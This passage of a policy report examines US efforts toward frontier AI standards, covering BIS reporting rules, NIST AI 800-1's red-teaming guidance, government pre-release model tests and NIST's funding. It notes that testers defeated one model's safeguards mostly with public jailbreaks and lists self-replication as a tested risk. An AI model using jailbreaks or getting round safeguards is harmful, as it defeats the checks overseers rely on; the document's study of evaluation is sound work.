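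The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administered the duty, estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also thought that developers had trained all or virtually all models then in use with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using it on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and never have to report. But a computing threshold is easy to enforce, because a developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards without judging what the model might do.

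### How NIST's guidance could have acquired legal force

The duty to report red-team results depended on four steps:

1. NIST publishes guidance on red-teaming, as section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order required.
2. Commerce requires developers to report how their models performed in tests based on that guidance, and to describe what they did to improve the results.
3. BIS sends out the demands and collects the answers. It could use the president's powers under the Defense Production Act because an earlier executive order had delegated them to Commerce, which passed them on to the bureau.
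4. The Act supplies the penalty for refusing.

The penalty comes from section 705 of the Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The section lets the president obtain information needed to administer the Act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Anyone who wilfully fails to provide it can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply*, BIS may subpoena a company that ignores a survey, and the government may then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A $10,000 fine would matter little to a company that can afford 50,000 AI chips, but its executives would take the risk of prison or contempt of court more seriously.

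NIST had no role in demanding reports or penalising companies. If all four steps had worked, it could have remained a non-regulatory agency while BIS, part of the same department, made companies report on NIST's tests. This arrangement suits an agency that relies on companies' goodwill, though a developer might have spoken less freely to NIST if it expected BIS to use NIST's next document in a questionnaire.

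The timing was awkward from the start. Commerce had to impose the duty within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, but NIST's guidance was not due until July. In the meantime, developers were to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on four subjects:

- whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
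- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

BIS met its deadline by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The government could therefore compel some reporting before NIST had published any guidance on the tests.

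### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS next tried to turn its single survey into a regular duty. The Federal Register (2024) published BIS's proposal on 11 September, with a month for comments. The proposal would have added a section, 702.7, to BIS's regulations on industrial surveys.

Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, the company would confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report. BIS expected compliance to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year.

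Parts of the proposal were precise enough to be an enforceable standard. For example, BIS specified in a one-sentence note that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, counts as two operations. A developer that performed 6 × 10^25 of these steps would reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations and have to report, but if each step counted once it would fall below the threshold. With the note, an inspector and a company should get the same total.

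BIS was much less precise about the tests. Its questions would cover results in "relevant AI red-team testing", but it did not say how a company should conduct these tests or what made one relevant. It used the executive order's general definition of red-teaming. Biden had called for results "based on guidance developed by NIST", but BIS left those words out of both its summary of the order and its own requirements, and its proposal does not mention NIST's guidance anywhere else.

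BIS gave no reason for the omission. A likely one is that NIST had not finished its text, since the government filed the proposal for publication on 9 September, the day comments closed on NIST's draft. BIS could perhaps have added NIST's methods later. It planned to send its questions separately, and the topics it listed were a minimum, so it could have told developers in a future questionnaire to report their results on a particular NIST test. Under the proposed rule, though, a company could have reported whatever tests it had designed itself.

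### Reporting a result and passing a test

Suppose NIST had finished Misuse Test A, and BIS had asked for results on it. A developer completes a large training run in February and notifies BIS by 15 April. BIS sends its questions, and within 30 days the developer reports that graders found usable help in 40 of its model's 1,000 answers, against an invented pass mark of 4. The developer also describes the filter it has since added. It has then done everything the rule requires and may release the model the next day.

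A second developer's model gives only 2 usable answers, but the company deliberately does not report to BIS. The company may have committed a crime, even though its model is safer than the first developer's. Neither the order nor the proposed rule set a maximum number of dangerous answers or gave BIS the power to delay a release.

It is less clear whether a developer had to run the tests at all. The interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for self-replication had no result to report. The permanent wording covered results in tests based on NIST's guidance, which could mean that companies had to run those tests. Chilson quotes a letter to the Commerce Secretary in which twenty state attorneys general read it that way. BIS's proposal did not explicitly require companies to run tests.

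A duty to report can still change what companies do. Executives may hesitate to release a model after sending the government a bad result, and officials who see that result can ask for changes or warn other agencies. Results from a common test would also help NIST work out a reasonable pass mark. But section 705 generally keeps the information confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Customers and outside researchers would therefore probably not have seen the scores, which would have limited public pressure on companies.

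NIST's guidance might also have affected companies through negligence and deception cases. Chilson, formerly chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that courts could adopt NIST's testing standards as the level of care they expect in negligence cases. The commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to follow a guideline. Neither possibility depended on the Defense Production Act, but a developer could not know in advance how a court would use a NIST document.

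### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the government could get the goods it needed for defence. Critics thought Biden was using it for a different purpose. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, Chilson argued that the Act exists to encourage production in an emergency, whereas the new duty placed continuing burdens on private companies and would, if anything, discourage them from producing AI. He saw no emergency, since the United States already led in AI. He also thought that a general reference to the Act could not replace legislation, which Congress was then considering.

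The attorneys general made a similar argument about production. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency".

The text of section 705 answers part of this, because it doesn't mention an emergency and since 2003 has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Chilson identified it as the most relevant provision. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also been sending compulsory surveys to other industries for years, as its 2015 rule shows. Biden used this power to gather information and did not use the Act's much stronger power, in Title I, to make companies give the government's orders priority.

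BIS justified its questions on defence grounds. It argued that makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need to add dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and how well their developers protected them from attack, and to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

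This answer works well for most of the questions. A defence department that might put a model into a missile launcher has an obvious reason to ask whether the model is reliable. The connection is weaker for "other information" on safety or national security risks, a category so open that BIS could have asked almost anything. Section 705 requires regulations that make officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power. A company might have had a reasonable case against a particular question, even if the duty as a whole was lawful.

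Critics also raised practical concerns. At the same hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, said the duty could scare off would-be innovators. That seems unlikely while the duty reached at most 15 companies, all of which BIS described as "well-resourced". Mace also cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the government would be creating a "target list" for foreign hackers. This concern is harder to dismiss, because the Act's penalties for officials who leak a company's information would not keep hackers out. BIS called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

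Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order at the hearing, saying it balanced innovation with equity. He did not answer the legal objection in his opening statement, and he agreed that Congress had more work to do.

Chilson also feared that the order would set a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own. A 2026 Lawfare article on a dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI developer Anthropic gives this fear some support. According to the article, Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the article points out that this would not make every demand lawful.

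The limits of section 705 matter more for an enforceable frontier standard than whether Biden stayed within them. Section 705 lets the government obtain information. It can plausibly support a demand for test results, but it is hard to see how it could support a rule that a model must score below 5 on Misuse Test A before release. Even if the order had survived and NIST had finished its guidance, a compulsory pass mark would have needed another legal basis, most likely a new statute.

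### What survived the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Comments on BIS's proposed rule had closed three months earlier, but BIS had not finished the rule. The current regulations on eCFR, the government's online edition, end at section 702.6, so the proposed 702.7 is not in force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its general power to survey industry, and in 2025 it moved to extend the mandatory programme through which it had planned to question AI developers. A later administration might therefore be able to ask developers about their red-team results again without a new regulation, as BIS did in January 2024, but it would still have to justify the questions under the Act.

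Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. According to the text on CustomsMobile, agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind, or propose to suspend, revise or rescind, any actions that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American leadership in AI.

NIST's finished documents remained available after the order ended. They had never bound anyone, and NIST's own statute allowed it to publish voluntary guidance on AI. Its announcement of the July 2024 documents was still online, with an update dated 6 February 2025, and NIST still listed the generative AI profile in 2026. Developers could still follow the advice, but the federal order that might have required them to report the results was no longer in force.

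In June 2026 Trump signed an order on early government access to powerful AI models. It gives NIST and three other bodies 60 days to decide which models are capable enough to qualify, CIO Dive reports. The order then encourages developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before public release. It explicitly rules out any requirement for a licence or advance clearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), so a developer may decline.

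## How close did the US AI Safety Institute come to writing a frontier standard?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a unit inside NIST, came closest to writing a frontier standard with NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful AI models. The institute published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025. Both give developers much more detail than the AI RMF on what to assess, test and record. But neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, and the January draft is less strict than the July one on several points. In 2024 the institute also tested two frontier models alongside its British counterpart, with the developers' permission.

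### An institute without its own statute

The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden issued Executive Order 14110. Congress had passed no law to create the institute. Commerce placed it inside NIST, where it could use NIST's existing powers and take on tasks that the president had given the department. The institute's July 2024 draft of NIST's 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, describes its guidelines as consistent with the National AI Initiative Act and the executive order.

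This arrangement let Commerce set up the institute quickly, but it also let a later administration change the institute's job without asking Congress. When Trump revoked the executive order, the institute lost one of the two authorities it had cited. The other, the Initiative Act, remained.

Biden expanded the institute's remit in a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. He made the institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing of developers' models, before or after release. He also told it to issue guidance on how developers should "test, evaluate, and manage risks" from dual-use foundation models, as the institute notes in the January 2025 draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The executive order had given a similar task to the Secretary of Commerce rather than to the institute by name. The memorandum still gave the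 institute no power to demand a model from a company.

### The July 2024 draft

NIST AI 800-1 covers the risk that somebody will deliberately misuse a dual-use foundation model. The July draft's examples are weapons development, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It leaves out accidents, bias, hallucination and smaller, specialised models. It is mainly for the company that first develops a model, because that company has the most influence over the model's abilities, its safeguards and who can use it.

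The institute set seven objectives and suggested practices for meeting each one. Under each practice it listed recommendations and, for all but one practice in the July draft, the documents that could show what a developer had done. A count of the practices in both drafts gives these totals:

| Objective | What the developer should do | Practices in July 2024 | Practices in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
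| 1. Anticipate misuse | Work out who might misuse the model, how, and with what effect | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Plan | Decide how to keep the risk acceptable | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Protect the model | Stop thieves and other intruders from obtaining it | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Measure the risk | Test the model's abilities and attack its safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Decide on release | Add safeguards and assess the risk that remains | 3 | 3 |
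| 6. Monitor | Look for misuse, respond to it and encourage people to report it | 5 | 5 |
| 7. Disclose | Publish reports and share information about incidents | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 21 | 20 |

Under the July draft, a developer planning a new model starts by writing "threat profiles". Each profile describes a malicious actor, what the actor wants to do, and which of the model's abilities could help. One might describe a trained biologist who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer estimates how much harm the biologist could do, and how much the model would add to what the biologist could achieve with other tools. The developer also predicts the new model's abilities by comparing it with existing models.

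The developer then sets a risk threshold for each profile, weighing the model's benefits against the possible harm. Before training begins, it checks whether it could keep the model from being stolen. If the risk of theft is too high, it should "adjust or halt further development". Once it has a model, it can start with tests that need few resources and move to more precise ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. It should release the model only if the risk falls within its own tolerance, preferably with a margin of safety.

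The draft's documentation recommendations come closest to an enforceable standard. For every test of a model's abilities, the institute suggests that developers describe the method "in enough detail to reproduce it". An assessor could check this by asking another laboratory to repeat the test from the description. The institute also suggests that developers record their risk thresholds and their reasons for concluding that a release is acceptable, and that they share information about their practices with independent recipients who could expose any failings publicly.

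But a developer could choose different practices if it explained why they worked at least as well, and the institute didn't name anyone to judge the explanation. The institute also called each objective "an aspirational outcome", wording that would be hard to enforce.

The institute had scientific reasons for leaving out numerical limits, as NIST had with the generative AI profile. Testers may have less time than a determined criminal, and the few people who understand biological weapons often cannot discuss what they know. There were also no good methods for checking whether safeguards would work in real use.

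### Judging a red-team exercise

Practice 4.2, on red-teaming, is one of the most detailed in 800-1. Under the July draft, a developer should verify that an "adequately resourced" red team cannot misuse the model before concluding that an attacker is unlikely to succeed. The team should consist of independent outside experts with a clear goal and at least as much information about the system as an attacker would have. If the real task is too dangerous, they can attempt a safer one that requires similar skills.

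Suppose the developer in the earlier example hires four outside biologists for ten days. They try to get the model, with its safeguards on, to produce complete instructions for growing a harmless bacterium that is similarly difficult to culture. None of them succeeds, though one gets eight of the ten steps. The developer records all this and releases the model.

An assessor can confirm that the biologists came from outside the company and had a written goal, and she can read their results. If any of these were missing, she would have a clear criticism, and if practice 4.2 were compulsory, she could reasonably fail the developer.

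The assessor would find it much harder to say whether the exercise was good enough. The threat profile concerned a biologist with six months, but the red team had ten days. The institute tells developers to account for such gaps when they interpret the results, and this developer has written a paragraph explaining why the gap is small. The assessor may find that unconvincing, but she has no minimum number of days to cite. She also has no rule on whether eight steps out of ten count as success.

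Even if the biologists had succeeded, the developer could have added a filter and carried on. The developer would need reliable evidence that the filter worked, but the institute asks it only to "consider" repeating the red-team exercise.

For the assessor to pass or fail the developer, somebody would have to settle at least the following:

- which tasks the red team must attempt, and what counts as success
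- the team's minimum size, skills, time and access to the model
- how many successes are too many
- which changes to the model require a new exercise
- who decides whether a team is competent and independent

NIST could have helped with most of these. For example, it could have given several teams the same model and task to see how much their results differed. If one team succeeded twenty times and another never did, a limit on successes would mean little until NIST understood the difference. NIST could then have proposed a limit, but it had no authority to impose one.

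In January the institute made the practice more precise by telling developers to choose a measure of the red team's success and to make sure that any substitute task was at least as easy as the harm it stood for. The reasoning is that a team that fails at the substitute probably could not cause the harm either. An assessor could ask an expert whether the substitute really was as easy, but the developer would still choose both the task and the measure.

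### What the commenters wanted

The institute received comments on the July draft from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Some wanted the draft to be easier to apply to the most dangerous models, while others worried about what would happen if lawmakers made it compulsory.

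Schuett, Williams and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, pointed out in their published response, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that developers might not know whether the guidelines applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models already met the measurable parts of the definition, such as having tens of billions of parameters, though few if any posed serious risks. They suggested naming some models that were likely to qualify, such as any trained with more than 10^26 operations.

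Their main objection was to risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. They argued that estimates of these were too unreliable for deciding whether a company should release a model. They preferred to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do before it needs particular safeguards. For instance, a developer might decide that a model needs strong protection against theft and misuse once novices using it complete a laboratory procedure twice as often as novices using a search engine. An assessor could check that result much more easily than a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million.

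Schuett and colleagues also wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a "safety case" before release. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An assessor would have had one document to examine, but somebody would still have had to decide what counted as safe enough.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, was more worried about enforcement. SIIA (2024) warned that policymakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as in Colorado, so regulators might require practices that nobody knew how to carry out. It asked the institute to provide technical guidance on every practice and to label any practice without such guidance "aspirational".

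This is a reasonable concern, because a law that copied Practice 4.2 would leave companies guessing how large a red team they needed. But it is also a reason to write more precise guidance, which SIIA also wanted. Its objection to Objective 5 is less convincing. SIIA claimed that people would expect developers to eliminate any possibility of harm before release, even though the institute had told developers to weigh benefits against risks and set their own risk tolerance.

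In a joint response, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society thought the scope was too narrow, because misuse often involves bias and discrimination (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). For example, most victims of sexual deepfakes are women, and tools for detecting such images might work badly for LGBTQ+ people. The two groups wanted developers to consult social scientists and affected groups as well as technical experts, and to be more open about how they calculated their risk tolerance.

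In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for separate advice for open and closed models, a way to report incidents, and attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, noted in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that accidents and misaligned AI systems would also need guidance.

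### What changed in January 2025

The institute released its second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Several of the changes match what commenters had asked for, though the institute did not attribute them to particular commenters in its summary of the changes.

For instance, SIIA, CDT and GovAI had all wanted more on companies other than the original developer. The institute added a section on eight groups, from cloud providers to the general public. Platforms that host models, for example, could write terms of service against misuse and report evidence of it. The institute also gave more attention to open models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. It suggested that developers might offer a model through their own online interface, where they can withdraw access, before publishing the weights.

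In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had suggested reorganising the objectives around a model's life cycle. The US AI Safety Institute kept the seven objectives but added a diagram linking them to stages of the cycle.

As SIIA had recommended, it also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. This avoids counting information that anyone can find in a library as a risk of the model. But if one company releases a model that gives substantial help with a cyberattack, the baseline can rise, and the next company can argue that its own equally capable model adds almost nothing. An assessor would need to know which existing tools to compare a model with, and the institute did not specify a list of tools or a date for the baseline.

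The institute did not adopt GovAI's threshold of 10^26 operations or recommend safety cases in the main text. It continued to exclude accidents. It also did not add bias and discrimination to the scope, though CDT accepted in its comments on the January draft that one document could not cover every risk.

The most important change for an assessor was in Practice 2.1. Under the July draft, developers were to define and record a risk threshold for each threat profile. Under the January draft, they were to work out which safeguards each dangerous ability would require and record why those safeguards were adequate. This resembles GovAI's capability thresholds because it ties safeguards to what a model can do. But the institute did not ask developers to specify in advance the test result at which a safeguard becomes necessary.

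Under the January draft, a release should still fall within the company's risk tolerance, but the thresholds are no longer on the list of documents to keep. With the July version, an assessor could at least have compared a release with the company's written limit.

The institute loosened its wording elsewhere too:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Go ahead only if the developer has adequately managed the risk | If it cannot do so, decide whether to modify or delay the release |
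| Cancelling a release | Listed as an option | No longer listed |
| Choosing a red team | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |
| Sharing information on risk management | Give it to independent recipients who can hold the company to account | Share it with other companies and organisations, as appropriate, to advance safety science |
| If safeguards are not enough | It may be right not to develop the model at all | It may be right to delay development |

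Under the January draft, a company could still cancel a dangerous model or hire an independent red team, but an assessor would have less text to cite against a company that did neither. The institute also added "voluntary" to the draft's opening sentence, and gave no reason for the softer wording. It may have taken seriously the warning that lawmakers would copy its text, or wanted guidelines that small developers and developers of open models could use.

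The institute moved away from SIIA's advice on one point. It began calling an objective a "target" outcome instead of an "aspirational" one, but added a footnote warning that the science might not yet allow developers to achieve every objective fully.

CDT called the January draft "a marked improvement" but still asked the institute to explicitly encourage developers to use independent experts, as the July draft had done for red teams. CDT also wanted a clearer purpose for each document developers were to produce, and more protection for users' privacy when companies monitor for misuse.

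### The new appendices

Three new appendices brought 800-1 closer to a technical standard. One explains how to measure misuse risk, using tests that range from written questions to experiments in which a model advises someone in a real laboratory. It also covers how to grade them. When a question has no single right answer, an expert has to judge whether the response would help a malicious actor. The institute warns that using an AI system as the grader can introduce further error.

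The guide is most useful where it explains what each kind of test can show. If a model does badly on a quiz that is much easier than the real task, that is some evidence that it cannot help with the task. If it does well, the developer has learned much less and needs a harder test. An "uplift study" measures how well people perform a task with an AI assistant, so it can detect when a person and a model together can do something neither could alone. The institute considers this the only directly meaningful test for some tasks. Developers could use the guide to design good experiments, but it does not require any particular one.

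The appendix on chemical and biological misuse applies the objectives to specific threats. It gives three examples of attackers outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess each one's laboratory experience, time, access to materials and skill at bypassing a model's safeguards, then consider which obstacles the model would help that attacker overcome.

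NIST also suggests that government agencies could supply threat profiles, since they know things about real attackers that companies do not. This could have fixed part of the problem with Practice 4.2. If every developer had to test against the same profile, such as a biologist with six months, an assessor could tell much more easily whether a red team was adequate. The institute presented the idea only as a way for government and companies to work together.

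The appendix seems less finished than the rest of the draft. The institute warns that some section numbers and cross-references in the appendix may not match the main text. In the appendix, it also invites developers to consider unintentional harm by researchers, although the main text excludes accidents.

The last appendix applies the guidelines to cyber misuse, where one ability can create several threats. A footnote in the main text gives the example of a model that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. A criminal gang and a foreign government might use the model differently, so the developer may need a separate threat profile for each.

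### Two drafts and no confirmed final text

The institute accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. Secondary accounts disagree about whether a final version followed. NIST's announcement, last updated on 4 February 2025, describes only the draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI, also mentions nothing later. It claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the January draft, but does not identify them.

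Both texts have "Public Draft" on their title pages, so a legislature that wanted to use 800-1 would have to specify a version. A law based on the July draft could require companies to record their risk thresholds, but one based on the January draft would have to add that requirement.

### Tests that depended on consent

In August 2024, while the July draft was open for comment, the institute signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was legally required to sign. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with each company on safety research.

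The institute and the UK AI Safety Institute used this access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which the American testers defeated in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public.

In the cyber tests, the American institute gave o1 40 public challenges, in which a model typically has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 45 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best of the other models tested. On AI development tasks, o1 did about as well as the best of the others. These figures are for models from late 2024 and are of little use for judging newer ones.

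The two institutes called their findings preliminary because they had tested the models for a limited time and with limited resources. They compared the models with one another and sometimes with human experts, but set no required score for either model. Anthropic released its model in October, and the institutes published their results on it in November. OpenAI released o1 in early December, about two weeks before the institutes published their results on that model. The companies could consider what the testers told them, but they still decided whether to release their models.

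The tests still provided practice that a future standard would need. They gave government scientists experience with unreleased models and showed that two countries' institutes could examine the same model together. But a standard would have to apply equally to a company that refused to cooperate.

### The unit's work in 2025 and 2026

The unit, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, has continued to test models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI did not need the company's permission because DeepSeek had published the weights, but it can test open models this way only after their release. For unreleased and closed models, CAISI still relies on cooperation, and it has added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

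NIST's later documents in the 800 series deal mainly with methods. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from early 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST AI 800-3 covers statistical methods for analysing test results, and NIST AI 800-4 discusses the difficulties of monitoring AI systems in use. Better methods could eventually support a test that different laboratories can repeat, but none of these documents requires a developer to run a test or achieve a score.

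CAISI also announced a programme of work on AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* on 17 February 2026. It plans to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. It began by asking for information on agent security, with responses due on 9 March.

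The initiative addresses a gap, since GovAI had asked in 2024 for advice on monitoring agents and the main text of the January draft gave none. But NIST presents the initiative largely as a way to increase confidence in agents and speed up their adoption. The announcement imposes no requirement on developers and leaves industry to lead the writing of the standards.

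## Did NIST have the money, staff and buildings for the work?

In 2024 NIST had enough people to write voluntary guidance on a tight schedule, but it never had the money for a large, permanent programme of frontier testing. Congress cut its budget in March of that year, about halfway through the 270 days that Executive Order 14110 gave it for its main tasks. NIST paid for the AI Safety Institute's first year out of its existing laboratory funds. It then asked for another $47.7 million for AI, but Congress kept its laboratory funding flat. In 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, was running on about $11 million a year.

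### What NIST asked for and what Congress granted

The US government's fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal year 2024 covered nearly all the work due under the order. Each year the president requests money for NIST, and Congress decides how much to appropriate.

NIST can't spend all of its appropriation on its own work, because part of it is earmarks, money that Congress has NIST pass on to outside projects. The earmarks in the 2024 budget included money for new equipment for universities, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024).

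The figures in the table are in millions of dollars. Most come from two sets of slides that NIST officials presented, both titled *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024; Gates and Szakal, 2026).

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total requested | – | about 1,632 | 1,498.5 |
| Total granted | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 |
| Earmarks within that total | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 |
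| Left for NIST's own programmes | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 |
| Laboratories, requested | – | 995 | 975.0 |
| Laboratories, granted | 890.5 | 857.2 | 857.2 |
| Increase for AI, requested | – | 5 | 47.7 |
| Increase for AI, granted | part of the request | no new money | no new money |
| AI Safety Institute, requested | – | 10, by four senators | 40.1 |
| AI Safety Institute, granted | – | up to 10, from laboratory funds | no new money |

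NIST's 2024 request would have increased its funding, excluding earmarks, by almost a third. It asked for $358.5 million for new programmes and facilities and $41 million to cover inflation, on top of the $1,232.5 million it already had for its own programmes. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) describes the request as roughly level because its total was close to the 2023 total, but nearly a quarter of the 2023 total was earmarks.

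Congress instead cut NIST's total funding by 10 per cent. That figure overstates the cut to NIST's research, because some of the lost money had been earmarked for construction projects elsewhere. The laboratories lost $33 million, or just under 4 per cent, in a year when prices and salaries were rising. NIST's research account, which funds the laboratories, still grew because the earmarks in it more than tripled, from $62.5 million to $222.8 million.

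NIST's total spending on AI is harder to work out, because the work is spread across several programmes. AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards* gives a figure of $20 million for 2020. For later years, the requested increases are a better guide than any total.

The $5 million increase in the 2024 request was for AI research, including work on benchmarks, and was part of a larger sum for critical and emerging technologies. In written answers to the House science committee, NIST (2024) reported that the cuts had left it unable to invest more in those technologies. In January 2024 four senators had asked for an additional $10 million to launch the institute. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it, but NIST had to take the money from the $857 million it already had for its laboratories, which left less for its other research.

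Other programmes competed for the same funds. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws that companies use to secure their systems. By early 2024 the database was thousands of entries behind, and NIST redirected as much as $8.5 million a year to it, nearly as much as it could spend on the institute. To pay for this, NIST cut back on university grants and on in-person attendance at some standards committees. Those cuts were in cybersecurity rather than AI, but they show how a shortage of money can reduce NIST's influence on private standards, which depends on sending staff to committee meetings.

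### The request for fiscal year 2025

NIST's next request was much more ambitious. NIST's *FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) asked for $47.7 million more for AI, and for 44 new positions. The director, Laurie Locascio, presented this to Congress in May 2024 as a $50 million programme. Of that, $40.1 million was for the institute and $9.9 million for AI work in the laboratories. (NIST's written answers give the increase as $41.7 million. The budget submission and the June 2024 slides agree on $47.7 million, so the lower figure is probably a slip.)

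The institute had begun testing models before release, but only as a pilot. NIST wanted to turn the pilot into what it called "a reliable apparatus" and to develop new ways of testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards in fields such as cyber operations and biology. This work was much closer to what a frontier standard would need than anything NIST could pay for in 2024.

House Republicans instead proposed cutting NIST's budget by 6 per cent, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). Congress extended the previous year's funding rather than pass an ordinary budget for the year, and the laboratories received $857.2 million again.

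NIST was short of money even though its AI work had support in Congress and outside it. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a January memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described widespread agreement among lawmakers that NIST should be the focal point of federal AI work. Senator Mike Rounds, who had objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to give the government technical help on AI. In a letter that Public Knowledge (2025) published in May 2025, a coalition including Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University asked the House to fund NIST's AI work in full. But any increase had to compete with every other claim on a limited budget.

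### What Anthropic proposed in 2023

Six months before the executive order, Anthropic's policy memo *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) proposed giving NIST $15 million more than in fiscal year 2023 and 22 more positions. These figures included the $5 million that NIST had already requested and about 11 positions that Anthropic thought were part of that request. Anthropic estimated that this would double NIST's AI staff.

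The memo traced the shortage back several years. According to Anthropic's reading of the budget papers, Congress last met NIST's request for AI staff in full in the 2020 budget, which led to 12 new positions at the start of 2021. Congress only partly met the requests for 2022 and 2023, and staffing levelled off from early 2022. NIST's requests had also shrunk, from $25 million more for AI in fiscal year 2021 to only $5 million for 2024, even though ChatGPT had by then made AI a national priority.

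Anthropic wanted NIST to catalogue the tests that researchers already used, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design better ones. It also suggested that NIST run a central, voluntary testing service for language models, based on its long-running programme for facial recognition, in which companies submit their software and can compare the results. A similar programme for language models could have supplied the common test that NIST's guidance lacked, and companies would have had a commercial reason to take part.

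*An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the blog post that accompanied Anthropic's memo, presented the funding as a simpler, "shovel ready" idea alongside calls for a new regulator or a pause in AI development. Anthropic had an interest in promoting the funding, since it might prefer measurement to licensing. But the argument about capacity holds whatever Anthropic's motive, because a licensing body would also have needed valid tests.

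The timing of the proposal mattered at least as much as the amount. If Congress had passed a budget promptly in October 2023, it could have paid for recruits who started before much of the drafting was done. Congress passed the budget in March 2024, about four months before NIST's main tasks were due. The larger request for 2025 could not have helped with those tasks, because that fiscal year began more than two months after the July deadline.

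### How many people worked on AI

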